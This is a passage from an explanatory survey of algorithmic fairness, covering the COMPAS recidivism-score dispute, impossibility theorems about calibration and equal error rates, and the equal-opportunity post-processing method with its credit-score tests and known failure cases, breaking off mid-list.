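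Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three other critics of ProPublica, argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Among people labelled low-risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, so the groups match only approximately.

Some critics also objected to treating a medium score as a warning. If only high scores count, the false positive rates fall to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio rises from about two to about three.

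### How base rates create the gap

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that a gap in error rates follows from simple arithmetic. In a group of N people with a base rate of p, pN people reoffend. The score misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and correctly flags the other pN(1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value, PPV, determines how many wrong flags come with the correct ones. If it is 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. In general, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

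FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 600 people have the same positive predictive value, 60%, and the same false negative rate, 35%, but different base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Correctly flagged | 195 | 156 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 104 |
| People who don't reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

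If flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, the group with the lower base rate has a lower false positive rate. This is because a smaller share of its members are wrongly flagged and a larger share do not reoffend. In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51% and 39%, so a score with equal predictive values could not also have had equal false positive and false negative rates unless it never flagged anyone wrongly.

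The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova worked out the effect of a higher-risk label that led directly to a harsher penalty. If the label added 12 months to a sentence, then by ProPublica's figures, people who were not going to reoffend would serve an extra 5.4 months on average if they were Black and 2.8 months if they were white. If a high score led to extra support instead, the gap would favour Black defendants.

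Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about scores, before anyone applies a threshold. In their model, each combination of recorded features has a probability, which is the share of people with those features who reoffend. The features may reveal which group a person belongs to. A scoring rule sorts people by their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives each person a score between 0 and 1. Kleinberg and colleagues considered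 three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with a score of v reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

By the theorem, a scoring rule can satisfy all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, or the two groups have equal base rates.

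The proof uses only averages. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which means that x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, x has to equal both 1 − y and two-thirds of 1 − y. This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

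The score in the first section's loan example is calibrated in both groups, but it fails the balance conditions because good borrowers average 72% in group A and 56% in group B.

The three conditions are compatible when base rates are equal, but a particular score may still violate them. A court could always satisfy them by giving every defendant the shared base rate as a score, but a judge couldn't use that score to identify who was more likely to reoffend.

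Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their acceptance rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Among the applicants, 33% of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of younger ones. The bank satisfies both conditions by selecting 30% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones in each group, which is no better than selecting at random.

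Barocas and colleagues showed that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict in this way. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalises such results to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

### What the theorem leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one definition over another. Their theorem applies equally to a person who estimates risks, so it is not a reason to replace the software with a judge.

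The theorem doesn't rule out calibration with just one balance condition. Equal opportunity restricts only one kind of mistake, so it can coexist with equal predictive values, but combining them may greatly increase the other kind of mistake. For COMPAS, equal opportunity would mean equal false positive rates. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the predictive values equal at 59%, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data.

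Another option is to let the predictive values differ, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed, allows this. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white ones in ProPublica's data, the identity would give a positive predictive value of 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. A judge would then have reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

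A score can also stay calibrated while only the decisions based on it are adjusted to have equal error rates across groups. According to Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when a score that allows this exists. This satisfies a form of each side's demand, but the labels still have different predictive values across groups.

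Approximate compromises may be easier. In the example with two groups of 600, suppose the positive predictive value in the group with the higher base rate were 65% instead of 60%. That group's false positive rate would fall from 43% to 35%, which would more than halve the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. The court would need a more accurate score to achieve this without missing more reoffenders.

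Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the score is nearly perfect. Their proof doesn't settle how large a violation is worth accepting. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites 2023 research showing that, in practice, several criteria can be met at once if small violations are allowed, and that this becomes easier as models improve.

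The theorem also covers only yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example of a model that predicts a quantity and satisfies both calibration and balance, although its predictions are imperfect and the groups have different averages. Similar conflicts still arise for quantities under some conditions.

### Arrests instead of crimes

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by arrests. In an earlier study of its score, Northpointe had defined reoffending as an arrest serious enough for fingerprinting, followed by a charge. But police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

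Arrest data can distort comparisons of fairness if police catch offenders from one group more often. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and that police arrest 300 of them in the first group and 200 in the second. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. A score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests would be higher on average for the first group. The theorem's conflict would then come entirely from policing, because it doesn't arise when base rates are equal, as the true rates are here.

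Arrest records can also make correct predictions look like mistakes. The 100 reoffenders whom police miss in the first group, and the 200 in the second, are counted as not having reoffended. If the score flagged them, an auditor would record false positives. Conversely, the arrest of an innocent person makes a wrong prediction look correct.

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the health-care algorithm against diagnoses and blood tests. A court has no comparable record of crimes that police failed to solve, so neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's predictive values measure how well COMPAS predicts actual crime.

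### A mistake in ProPublica's data

Barenstein, an economist, found a separate problem with the two-year follow-up. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone the county scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of records. ProPublica left these people out if they had no new arrest but kept 998 who did, so everyone in the dataset with a later score was a reoffender.

Barenstein removed these 998 people, which reduced the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

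| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates can't change, because they involve only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change, since the extra reoffenders had almost the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders: 62% of them were labelled higher risk, compared with 63% of the others.

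ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's defence looks somewhat weaker, because the gap in positive predictive values grows from about four percentage points to six. About half of the people with a higher-risk label did not reoffend. Northpointe had used the same data and had not noticed the mistake.

### Changing what the theorem assumes

Other researchers have tried to achieve the equal predictive values that Northpointe's side asked for. As the loan example showed, a calibrated score doesn't guarantee labels with this property. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Etam Benger and Katrina Ligett present a method that uses a calibrated score to find the most accurate decisions that have it. Among the people flagged, the share who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and the same must hold among the people not flagged.

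On ProPublica's COMPAS data, the requirement reduces accuracy only from 66.3% to 65.6%. In both groups, 64% of flagged people and 33% of unflagged people reoffend. Benger and Ligett treated the scores as perfectly calibrated and used ProPublica's usual filters, which do not correct the mistake Barenstein found.

The method flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. No single cutoff gives matching results for white defendants, so the method decides some of their cases partly by chance. The closest single cutoff for them would be 6. Two defendants with the same score could therefore get different labels because of their race, and the stricter rule would apply to the Black defendant.

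Equalizing the predictive values also leaves the groups with very different error rates. Benger and Ligett looked for the version of their method with the most similar error rates, but a group's rates still differed from the overall rates by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The same calculation on ProPublica's original counts, from a slightly larger sample, gives about 10 points. Equalizing the predictive values therefore widened the gap in error rates that ProPublica had objected to.

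Penn and Patty instead try to create equal base rates. The theorem takes people's behaviour as given, but people may behave differently if they know what a favourable decision is worth. In this model, a person obeys a rule, such as a tax law, if

r × (TPR − FPR) ≥ c.

Here c is the personal burden of obeying, and r, the stakes, is the value of a favourable decision. TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who obeys, and FPR is the chance for someone who doesn't. An institution first equalises these chances across groups by adding randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both groups obey at the same rate, which also makes the predictive values equal.

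In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of obeying follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The average cost is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y, and a negative cost means someone prefers to obey anyway. Without any incentive, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y obey. If TPR is 70% and FPR is 50%, the institution could raise the share of group Y who obey to 50% by making a favourable decision worth 5 to them, while leaving it worth nothing to members of group X.

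The error rates and predictive values would then be equal, but the same decision would have very different consequences for the two groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable if one group's costs are higher across the whole range. In other cases, the stakes can be equal too. In one example, equal stakes raise obedience to 84% in both groups. In another, the institution has to reward people for breaking the rule, and obedience falls to 16% in both groups, from 50% in one and 84% in the other.

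The model suits taxes and benefits, where people can adjust their behaviour because they expect an institution to judge them later. It doesn't apply to past behaviour. COMPAS relies partly on a defendant's criminal record, which no incentive can change, and courts use the score before the behaviour it predicts.

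## Equality of opportunity: the 2016 method and its test on credit scores

ProPublica objected to COMPAS because its mistakes affected Black and white defendants unequally. A few months later, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* expressed a similar concern as a formal condition and gave a method for imposing it on an existing model. Hardt, then at Google, announced the work on 7 October 2016 in the blog post *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*. The full paper appeared in the proceedings of NIPS, where he had held his fairness workshop two years earlier.

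Checking the condition requires only three facts about each person in a sample: their group, the true outcome and the model's prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such a test "oblivious" because it does not use the features or the inner workings of the model. An outsider can therefore apply it to a secret commercial score, as ProPublica did.

### Two rules that fall short

Many organisations try to avoid discrimination by deleting the protected attribute. This often fails because other data still reveals the group, a problem called redundant encoding that Hardt had explained in 2014. Hardt, Price and Srebro add that deletion can fail even when nothing else in the data reveals the group. If a score predicts less well for a small group, good applicants from that group may fall below the common threshold more often, and a company that ignores group membership has little reason to improve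 the score for them.

Besides allowing a company to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay a loan, and a bank can tell exactly who they are. If it lends only to those 100 people, its acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, which violates demographic parity. To comply, it would have to refuse 20 good borrowers in group A, lend to 20 future defaulters in group B, or do some of each.

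### The two definitions

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the model's decision, with 1 for the favourable outcome or decision and 0 for the other. A model satisfies equalized odds if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

With y = 1, this makes the true positive rates equal, and with y = 0 the false positive rates. In other words, once the true outcome is fixed, the group makes no further difference to the chance of a favourable decision. Equal opportunity keeps only the part with y = 1:

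Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

In lending, equality of opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. It places no condition on people who would default. A perfect model satisfies both definitions because, in each group, it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default.

A score satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same outcome, the scores are distributed identically in every group. Any single threshold then produces the same error rates in every group. Scores rarely have this property when base rates differ, because the impossibility theorem rules it out for any calibrated score that predicts imperfectly.

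### Correcting a yes-or-no model

The method leaves the trained model alone and adds a step after it. This step uses only the model's decision and the person's group, and it may involve chance. With two groups, it has just four settings. For each group, the company chooses a probability p of approving someone the model approved, and a probability q of approving someone the model refused. The group's new rates are

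new TPR = TPR × p + (1 − TPR) × q

new FPR = FPR × p + (1 − FPR) × q.

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, four policies mark the corners of a four-sided region for each group: refusing everyone, at (0, 0); approving everyone, at (1, 1); following the model's prediction; and doing the opposite. By mixing these policies at random, the company can reach any point in this region but none outside it.

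Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where their regions overlap, while equal opportunity requires only that their points be at the same height. The company picks the allowed combination with the lowest expected loss from mistakes. The expected loss and the constraints are both sums of the four settings, each multiplied by a known number, so this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer solves almost instantly.

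Suppose the two groups are the same size, half of each would repay, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The model's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but its true positive rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. It therefore misclassifies 20% of group A and 30% of group B.

No adjustment can make the decisions about group B as accurate as those about group A, because the model doesn't contain the necessary information. To achieve equalized odds at the lowest cost, the company leaves group B alone and makes group A match it:

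0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2.

The solution is p = 73.3% and q = 6.7%. The company rejects more than a quarter of the group A applicants whom the model approved, and accepts one in 15 of those whom the model refused. Equal opportunity is less wasteful because it lets the company set p to 75% and q to zero, rejecting a quarter of the approved applicants in group A without accepting any of the refused ones.

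| | Group A: TPR | Group A: FPR | Group A: mistakes | Group B: mistakes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Equalized odds | 60% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 15% | 27.5% | 30% | 28.75% |

In both solutions, good applicants in group B still have a 60% chance of approval, so they gain nothing directly. But if refusing a good applicant cost between about 1.13 and 3 times as much as approving a bad one, the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity would be to raise the approval rate for good applicants in group B to 80%. The company would do this by approving half of the group B applicants whom the model had refused, which would also raise the group's false positive rate from 20% to 60%. If refusing a good applicant cost more than three times as much as approving a bad one, the cheapest solution would be to approve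 everyone.

### Correcting a score

A score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision, so a company that has the score can usually satisfy the condition at a lower cost. As the company lowers its threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, the true and false positive rates both rise from 0% to 100%. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each group has its own. The higher the curve, the better the score separates good applicants from bad ones in that group.

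To satisfy equal opportunity, the company picks one true positive rate and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. If the score varies smoothly, one fixed threshold per group is enough. The total cost has a single minimum as the rate varies, so a simple search finds the best rate.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups. With one threshold per group, the company can match both only where the groups' curves cross, and they may not cross anywhere useful. It can instead use two thresholds in a group, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random for those in between. This lets it reach points below the group's curve, so it can bring the better-predicted group down to the other's level. The best available combinations of rates lie along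 whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate.

The first section's loan example shows how strange the results can be. Each applicant has a score of 80%, 60% or 20%, and with a threshold of 50% the bank makes 46 mistakes about 200 people. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the cheapest way to achieve equalized odds is:

- In group A, approve ten in 11 of the applicants with a score of 80%, and nobody else.
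- In group B, approve everyone with a score of 80% or 60%, and one in 11 of those with a score of 20%.

Both groups then have a true positive rate of 72.7% and a false positive rate of 27.3%, and the bank makes about 55 mistakes. An applicant from group A with a score of 60% has no chance of a loan, while one from group B with a score of 20% has a small chance. Even equal opportunity requires a lottery here, because only three scores are possible. The bank would keep its rule for group B unchanged and approve seven in eight of the group A applicants with a score of 80%, which brings the true positive rate to 70% in both groups and the number of mistakes to about 53.

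The bank has to use each applicant's group to do any of this, and US law may not allow it.

### How much a better method could save

Hardt, Price and Srebro prove that adjusting a finished model works as well as training a fair one from the start if the model's score is Bayes optimal. That is the best possible score, and it gives everyone the true probability of the outcome for people with their features and group.

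Their argument starts with a fair classifier that uses every feature. Before the classifier decides, each applicant's features are replaced with those of a randomly chosen person from the same group with the same probability of repaying. Among people who share a group and a probability, the features hold no further information about who will repay, so the swap leaves all the error rates unchanged. The decision now depends only on the score and the group. For any fair classifier, the adjustment step could therefore have produced an equally good one.

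Real scores are only approximately optimal. Let R̂ be the score a company has and R* the optimal one. The distance between them, d(R̂, R*), is the largest difference between the shares of people who score above the same threshold, for any threshold, group and true outcome:

d(R̂, R*) = max over a, y and t of |Pr(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)|.

The theorem then guarantees that the company can adjust its own score to get a fair classifier Ŷ with

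expected loss of Ŷ ≤ expected loss of Y* + 2√2 × d(R̂, R*),

where Y* is the best classifier that satisfies the same condition. It holds for both equalized odds and equal opportunity. If each mistake costs 1 and the shares never differ by more than two percentage points, the adjusted classifier makes at most 5.7 more mistakes per 100 people than the best fair one.

That guarantee only compares the company's classifier with other fair ones, so even an optimal score can lose a lot of accuracy when the company imposes the condition. In practice, nobody knows the optimal score, so a company can't calculate how far its own score is from it. Only experiments can show how well the adjustment works on ordinary models.

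### Five lending rules on American credit scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro tested their definitions on credit scores from 2003. The data came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which linked the credit files of a random sample of Americans to Social Security records of their race. Lenders generally can't collect information on race for loans other than mortgages, so such data are rare.

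The scores are TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion, although the study calls them FICO scores, after the best-known brand. It compares four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the follow-up period, which lasted 18 months in the Federal Reserve's data. Counting every account partly avoids the problem of selective labels, because someone whom one lender would refuse still has a repayment record with others.

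Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. The study therefore models a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers are non-defaulters, so a loan to a defaulter loses 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as a loan to a non-defaulter earns. The lender maximises its profit under each of five rules.

| Rule | How the lender chooses | Share of maximum profit |
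|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of that group don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold, at the score where 82% of all people don't default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Group thresholds that approve the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two thresholds per group and a lottery between them, so that both error rates match | 80.2% |
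| Demographic parity | Group thresholds that approve the same share of everyone | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity removes the gap by definition, and it cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost.

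Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the score was most accurate for white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this, since white defaulters would then have a harder time getting loans than other defaulters. The lender has to treat everyone as if the score were only as accurate as it is for the group it predicts worst. The lender also lends more cautiously, so loans are slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

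Proxies for race probably don't explain the gap under the race-blind rule. The Federal Reserve built its own scoring model from the same files, then rebuilt it using people of a single race so that any feature that only stood in for race would lose its weight. The scores hardly changed. Average scores did differ a lot between groups, however. Black borrowers also defaulted more often than others with similar scores, while Asian borrowers defaulted less often. A lender that used race purely to maximise profit would therefore tend to hold Black applicants to a higher standard than a race-blind lender would.

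The percentages describe a hypothetical lender. Hardt, Price and Srebro note that an 18% chance of defaulting on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. They used the higher figure because it shows the difference between their two definitions more clearly. A real lender would also vary its interest rates, which the study leaves out.

The data have weaknesses too. The study describes its sample as 301,536 scores, but according to the Federal Reserve this was the number of credit files. About 20% of the people in those files had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Black people were less likely than others to have a score, and no choice of threshold helps an applicant without one. The records of race were also incomplete. Before 1981, the Social Security form offered only "white", "Black" and "other", so for about 40% of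 the people with a recorded race, the Federal Reserve had to estimate, partly from names and neighbourhoods, who would have chosen "Asian" or "Hispanic" on the newer form.

Equal opportunity is also not always more profitable for a lender than demographic parity. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the study, lets readers set loan thresholds for simulated applicants. The bank earns $300 from each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. The two groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores are distributed differently. In this example, equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity.

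### Who pays for poor predictions

Without a fairness constraint, the people a model predicts badly bear much of the harm from its errors, because applicants among them who would repay don't get loans. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that their conditions shift this burden to the company, which, unlike the applicants, can improve the predictions by collecting better data or finding features that predict repayment in every group.

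For example, suppose the earlier model, with true positive rates of 80% and 60%, is used on 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, with everything else as before. The bank could pay for research to make its predictions about group B as accurate as those about group A.

| Rule | Mistakes now | Mistakes after the research | Mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 210 | 200 | 10 |
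| Equal opportunity | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| Equalized odds | 300 | 200 | 100 |

With no constraint, the research would prevent only ten mistakes, so the bank may not bother. Under equal opportunity, it would prevent twice as many. Group A is now so large that the bank would rather raise group B's true positive rate to 80% than lower group A's, which means lending to more of group B's defaulters. Under equalized odds, the poor predictions about 100 people worsen the decisions about the other 900, and the research would prevent ten times as many mistakes as it would with no constraint.

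*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) makes a similar argument about errors in the records. If a company chooses its threshold for each group separately, mistakes in the minority's data don't affect its decisions about the majority, so the company has little reason to correct them. A fairness constraint links the two thresholds, so correcting the minority's data improves the decisions about both groups.

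The way a regulator measures fairness also affects whether companies collect data. Some measures multiply a group's result by its share of the data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) shows that under such a measure, a model can go from "fair" to "unfair" just because the company gathered more records about a minority. Measures that compare performance between groups avoid this problem if the model performs about equally well for everyone, because more records then give a more accurate estimate of a small gap.

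But equal opportunity can also weaken a firm's incentive to improve its model. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues modelled a firm that decides how much to spend on accuracy. They compared equal opportunity with equal treatment, which applies one threshold to everyone regardless of group. The firm spent less under equal opportunity because the condition forces it to reject some relatively safe applicants from the majority or accept riskier ones from the protected group, so it earns less from each improvement in accuracy. In a risky market, the firm responds to its less accurate model by raising the thresholds for both groups. Members of the protected group can then get fewer loans than under equal treatment.

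The two arguments make different assumptions about what the money buys. In the table above, the research improves predictions about group B alone. The firm in the model by Fu and colleagues can only buy a general improvement, which always improves predictions about the majority more than predictions about the protected group. Under equalized odds, better predictions about group A alone would be worth nothing to the bank, because it would still have to lower the accuracy of its decisions about group A to group B's level. The firm still spent less under equal opportunity when Fu and colleagues let the model learn from the people it approved, and when they let the protected group become as creditworthy as the majority.

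The incentive should work best if the company can improve its predictions about the disadvantaged group in particular, and for less than the avoided mistakes would have cost. The company also has to be able to fix the mistakes it pays for. A lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau can't rebuild them, though it could switch suppliers or add its own information. A lender that can leave a market, or lend less to everyone, may find that cheaper than research.

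Chen and colleagues, who split error into noise, bias and variance, argue that if a gap comes from small samples or missing features, a company should collect data instead of constraining the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro largely agree, and recommend their adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option. The two groups disagree about whether companies would collect the data without a constraint that makes their poor predictions expensive.

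Equal opportunity may also change what applicants do. *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) uses a standard economic model in which people decide whether to pay for the training that would qualify them for a job. The employer sees evidence such as test results but can't observe who is qualified. Two identical groups can then end up in different positions. If the employer expects few qualified applicants from one group, it demands stronger evidence from that group, so fewer of its members find the training worthwhile, and the employer's low expectations turn out to be correct.

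Requiring equal acceptance rates may not end this, because the employer may lower its standard for the disadvantaged group so far that training barely improves a member's chances, and too few of them train. In the model, requiring equal true positive rates does end it. Qualified people produce equally good evidence in both groups, so the employer has to apply the same standard to everyone to accept the same share of them, and both groups then gain equally from training. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to see the employer's predictions and the applicants' data, but not the employer's costs. The result depends on the groups being identical at the start, so that neither finds it harder to pay for training.

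### What equal error rates can't settle

The definitions rely on the recorded outcome being correct. Suppose 100 members of a group would repay, but the records wrongly list 20 of them as defaulters. A bank that equalises true positive rates would include only the other 80 in the group's rate, and would count any loan to the 20 as a mistake. Hardt, Price and Srebro acknowledge that a target may be unreliable or biased and that choosing one takes knowledge of the field. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost had such a target.

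Even with perfect records, Hardt, Price and Srebro don't regard passing their test as proof that a model is fair, or failing it as proof that it is unfair. They illustrate this with two imaginary situations that have identical statistics but seem to call for different judgements. Both are retold here as stories about loans, in which half of the applicants belong to group a = 1 and half to group a = −1, and the outcome y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who default.

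In the first story, the group affects repayment directly, and the bank has two features. The language an applicant speaks at home reveals their group exactly, but has no other connection with repayment. Their financial record, x, depends only on whether they are the kind of person who repays:

- Pr(repay | a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other.
- x equals y plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

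Without the record, the odds that an applicant will repay are e^(2a). A record of x multiplies the odds by e^(2x), giving e^(2(a + x)), so the most accurate score is a + x. This score gives one group a bonus and the other a penalty based on home language, which looks like profiling. The record x alone satisfies equalized odds, because people with the same outcome have the same distribution of records in both groups.

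In the second story, an applicant's odds of repaying depend only on income. They are e^(2z) for an income of z, measured on a scale where zero means an even chance. Incomes are higher on average in one group. Within group a, they follow a mixture of two bell curves, centred on a + 1 and a − 1. The proportions of people in these curves match those of repayers and defaulters, respectively, in the first story. The most accurate score is z, which doesn't use the group but fails equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to use z − a, which lowers the richer group's scores and raises the poorer group's.

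The following two applicants could appear in either story.

| | Applicant from group 1 | Applicant from group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First story | Record of 0, plus 1 for the group | Record of 2, minus 1 for the group |
| Second story | Income of 1 | Income of 1 |
| Most accurate score | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of repaying | 88% | 88% |
| Score that satisfies equalized odds | 0 | 2 |

In the first story, the correction removes a bonus that one applicant got for belonging to the favored group. In the second, it treats two people with the same income and the same chance of repaying differently, only because they belong to different groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro compare this to affirmative action and consider it a reasonable proposal, because it makes the bank rather than the disadvantaged group bear the burden of uncertain predictions.

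Groups, outcomes and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two stories, so any test based on them gives the same result in both. Calibration can't distinguish the stories either, since the most accurate score is calibrated in each. Giving an auditor all the features wouldn't help much, because income would always equal the financial record plus the group code, and the auditor couldn't tell from the data which of these affected repayment. To decide between the stories, the auditor would need outside evidence about causes, such as whether applicants became more likely to repay when their incomes rose.

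## How well the correction works: 11,000 models, a counterexample and a college

An organisation that wants equal error rates can alter the training data, build that constraint into the training, or adjust a finished model's decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the last approach, which researchers call post-processing. The practical question is which approach equalises the error rates with the fewest extra mistakes.

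### When correcting a finished model fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss, even though a much better fair rule exists. Srebro, one of the four researchers, had helped devise the method.

To retell their case, suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, half of whom would repay. Group 1 contains 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. The bank knows each applicant's group and whether they have a good payment record. In both groups, 80% of the people who would repay have a good record, as do 20% of those who would default.

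| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, good record | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Group 1, poor record | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Group 0, good record | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Group 0, poor record | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The classifier with the fewest mistakes lends to everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It makes 100 mistakes, but its true and false positive rates are both 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

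Post-processing uses only the model's decision and the person's group, which here are the same thing, so it can't separate good records from poor ones. It can equalize the error rates only by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, which leads to 500 mistakes. If the bank instead lent to everyone with a good record, it would satisfy equalized odds with 200 mistakes.

The 2016 near-optimality theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a score close to the true probability of repayment, and this bank kept only a yes-or-no decision. If the bank had kept the probabilities in the last column, post-processing could have selected exactly the people with good records by using a threshold of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0.

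However, post-processing can fail even when the model produces a score. In a second example, the bank has to use a model with only one feature. Group membership predicts repayment best, so the model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 90% and everyone in group 0 a score of 10%. These are the best scores a one-feature model can produce, but they are far from the true probabilities. Because everyone in a group has the same score, post-processing again cannot separate likely repayers from others in the group. A bank that imposed the constraint during training would have chosen the payment record as its feature instead.

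Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend doing both. The bank trains a model on half of its records under an approximate version of the constraint, then uses the other half to correct any remaining violation. If the error rates differ by at most five percentage points after training, the correction adds at most five mistakes per 100 people. Skipping the correction would be risky because a complex model can satisfy the constraint on its training records and still violate it on new people.

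The first step is too slow to compute exactly for almost any useful type of model. Woodworth and colleagues suggested a weaker condition that involves only the correlations between the score, the group and the outcome. For linear models, correcting the best model afterwards to meet this condition gives no more error than training with the condition from the start.

### Unprocessing 11,000 models

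The counterexample shows that post-processing can fail, but not how often it fails. By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that many of the comparisons were unfair for two reasons. A new method might do better only because its underlying model was more accurate. It might also have left a small gap in error rates, while post-processing had to remove the gap completely, which lowers accuracy more.

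Their solution, "unprocessing", reverses the usual correction. It works as follows:

1. Take any trained model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, and keep its scores.
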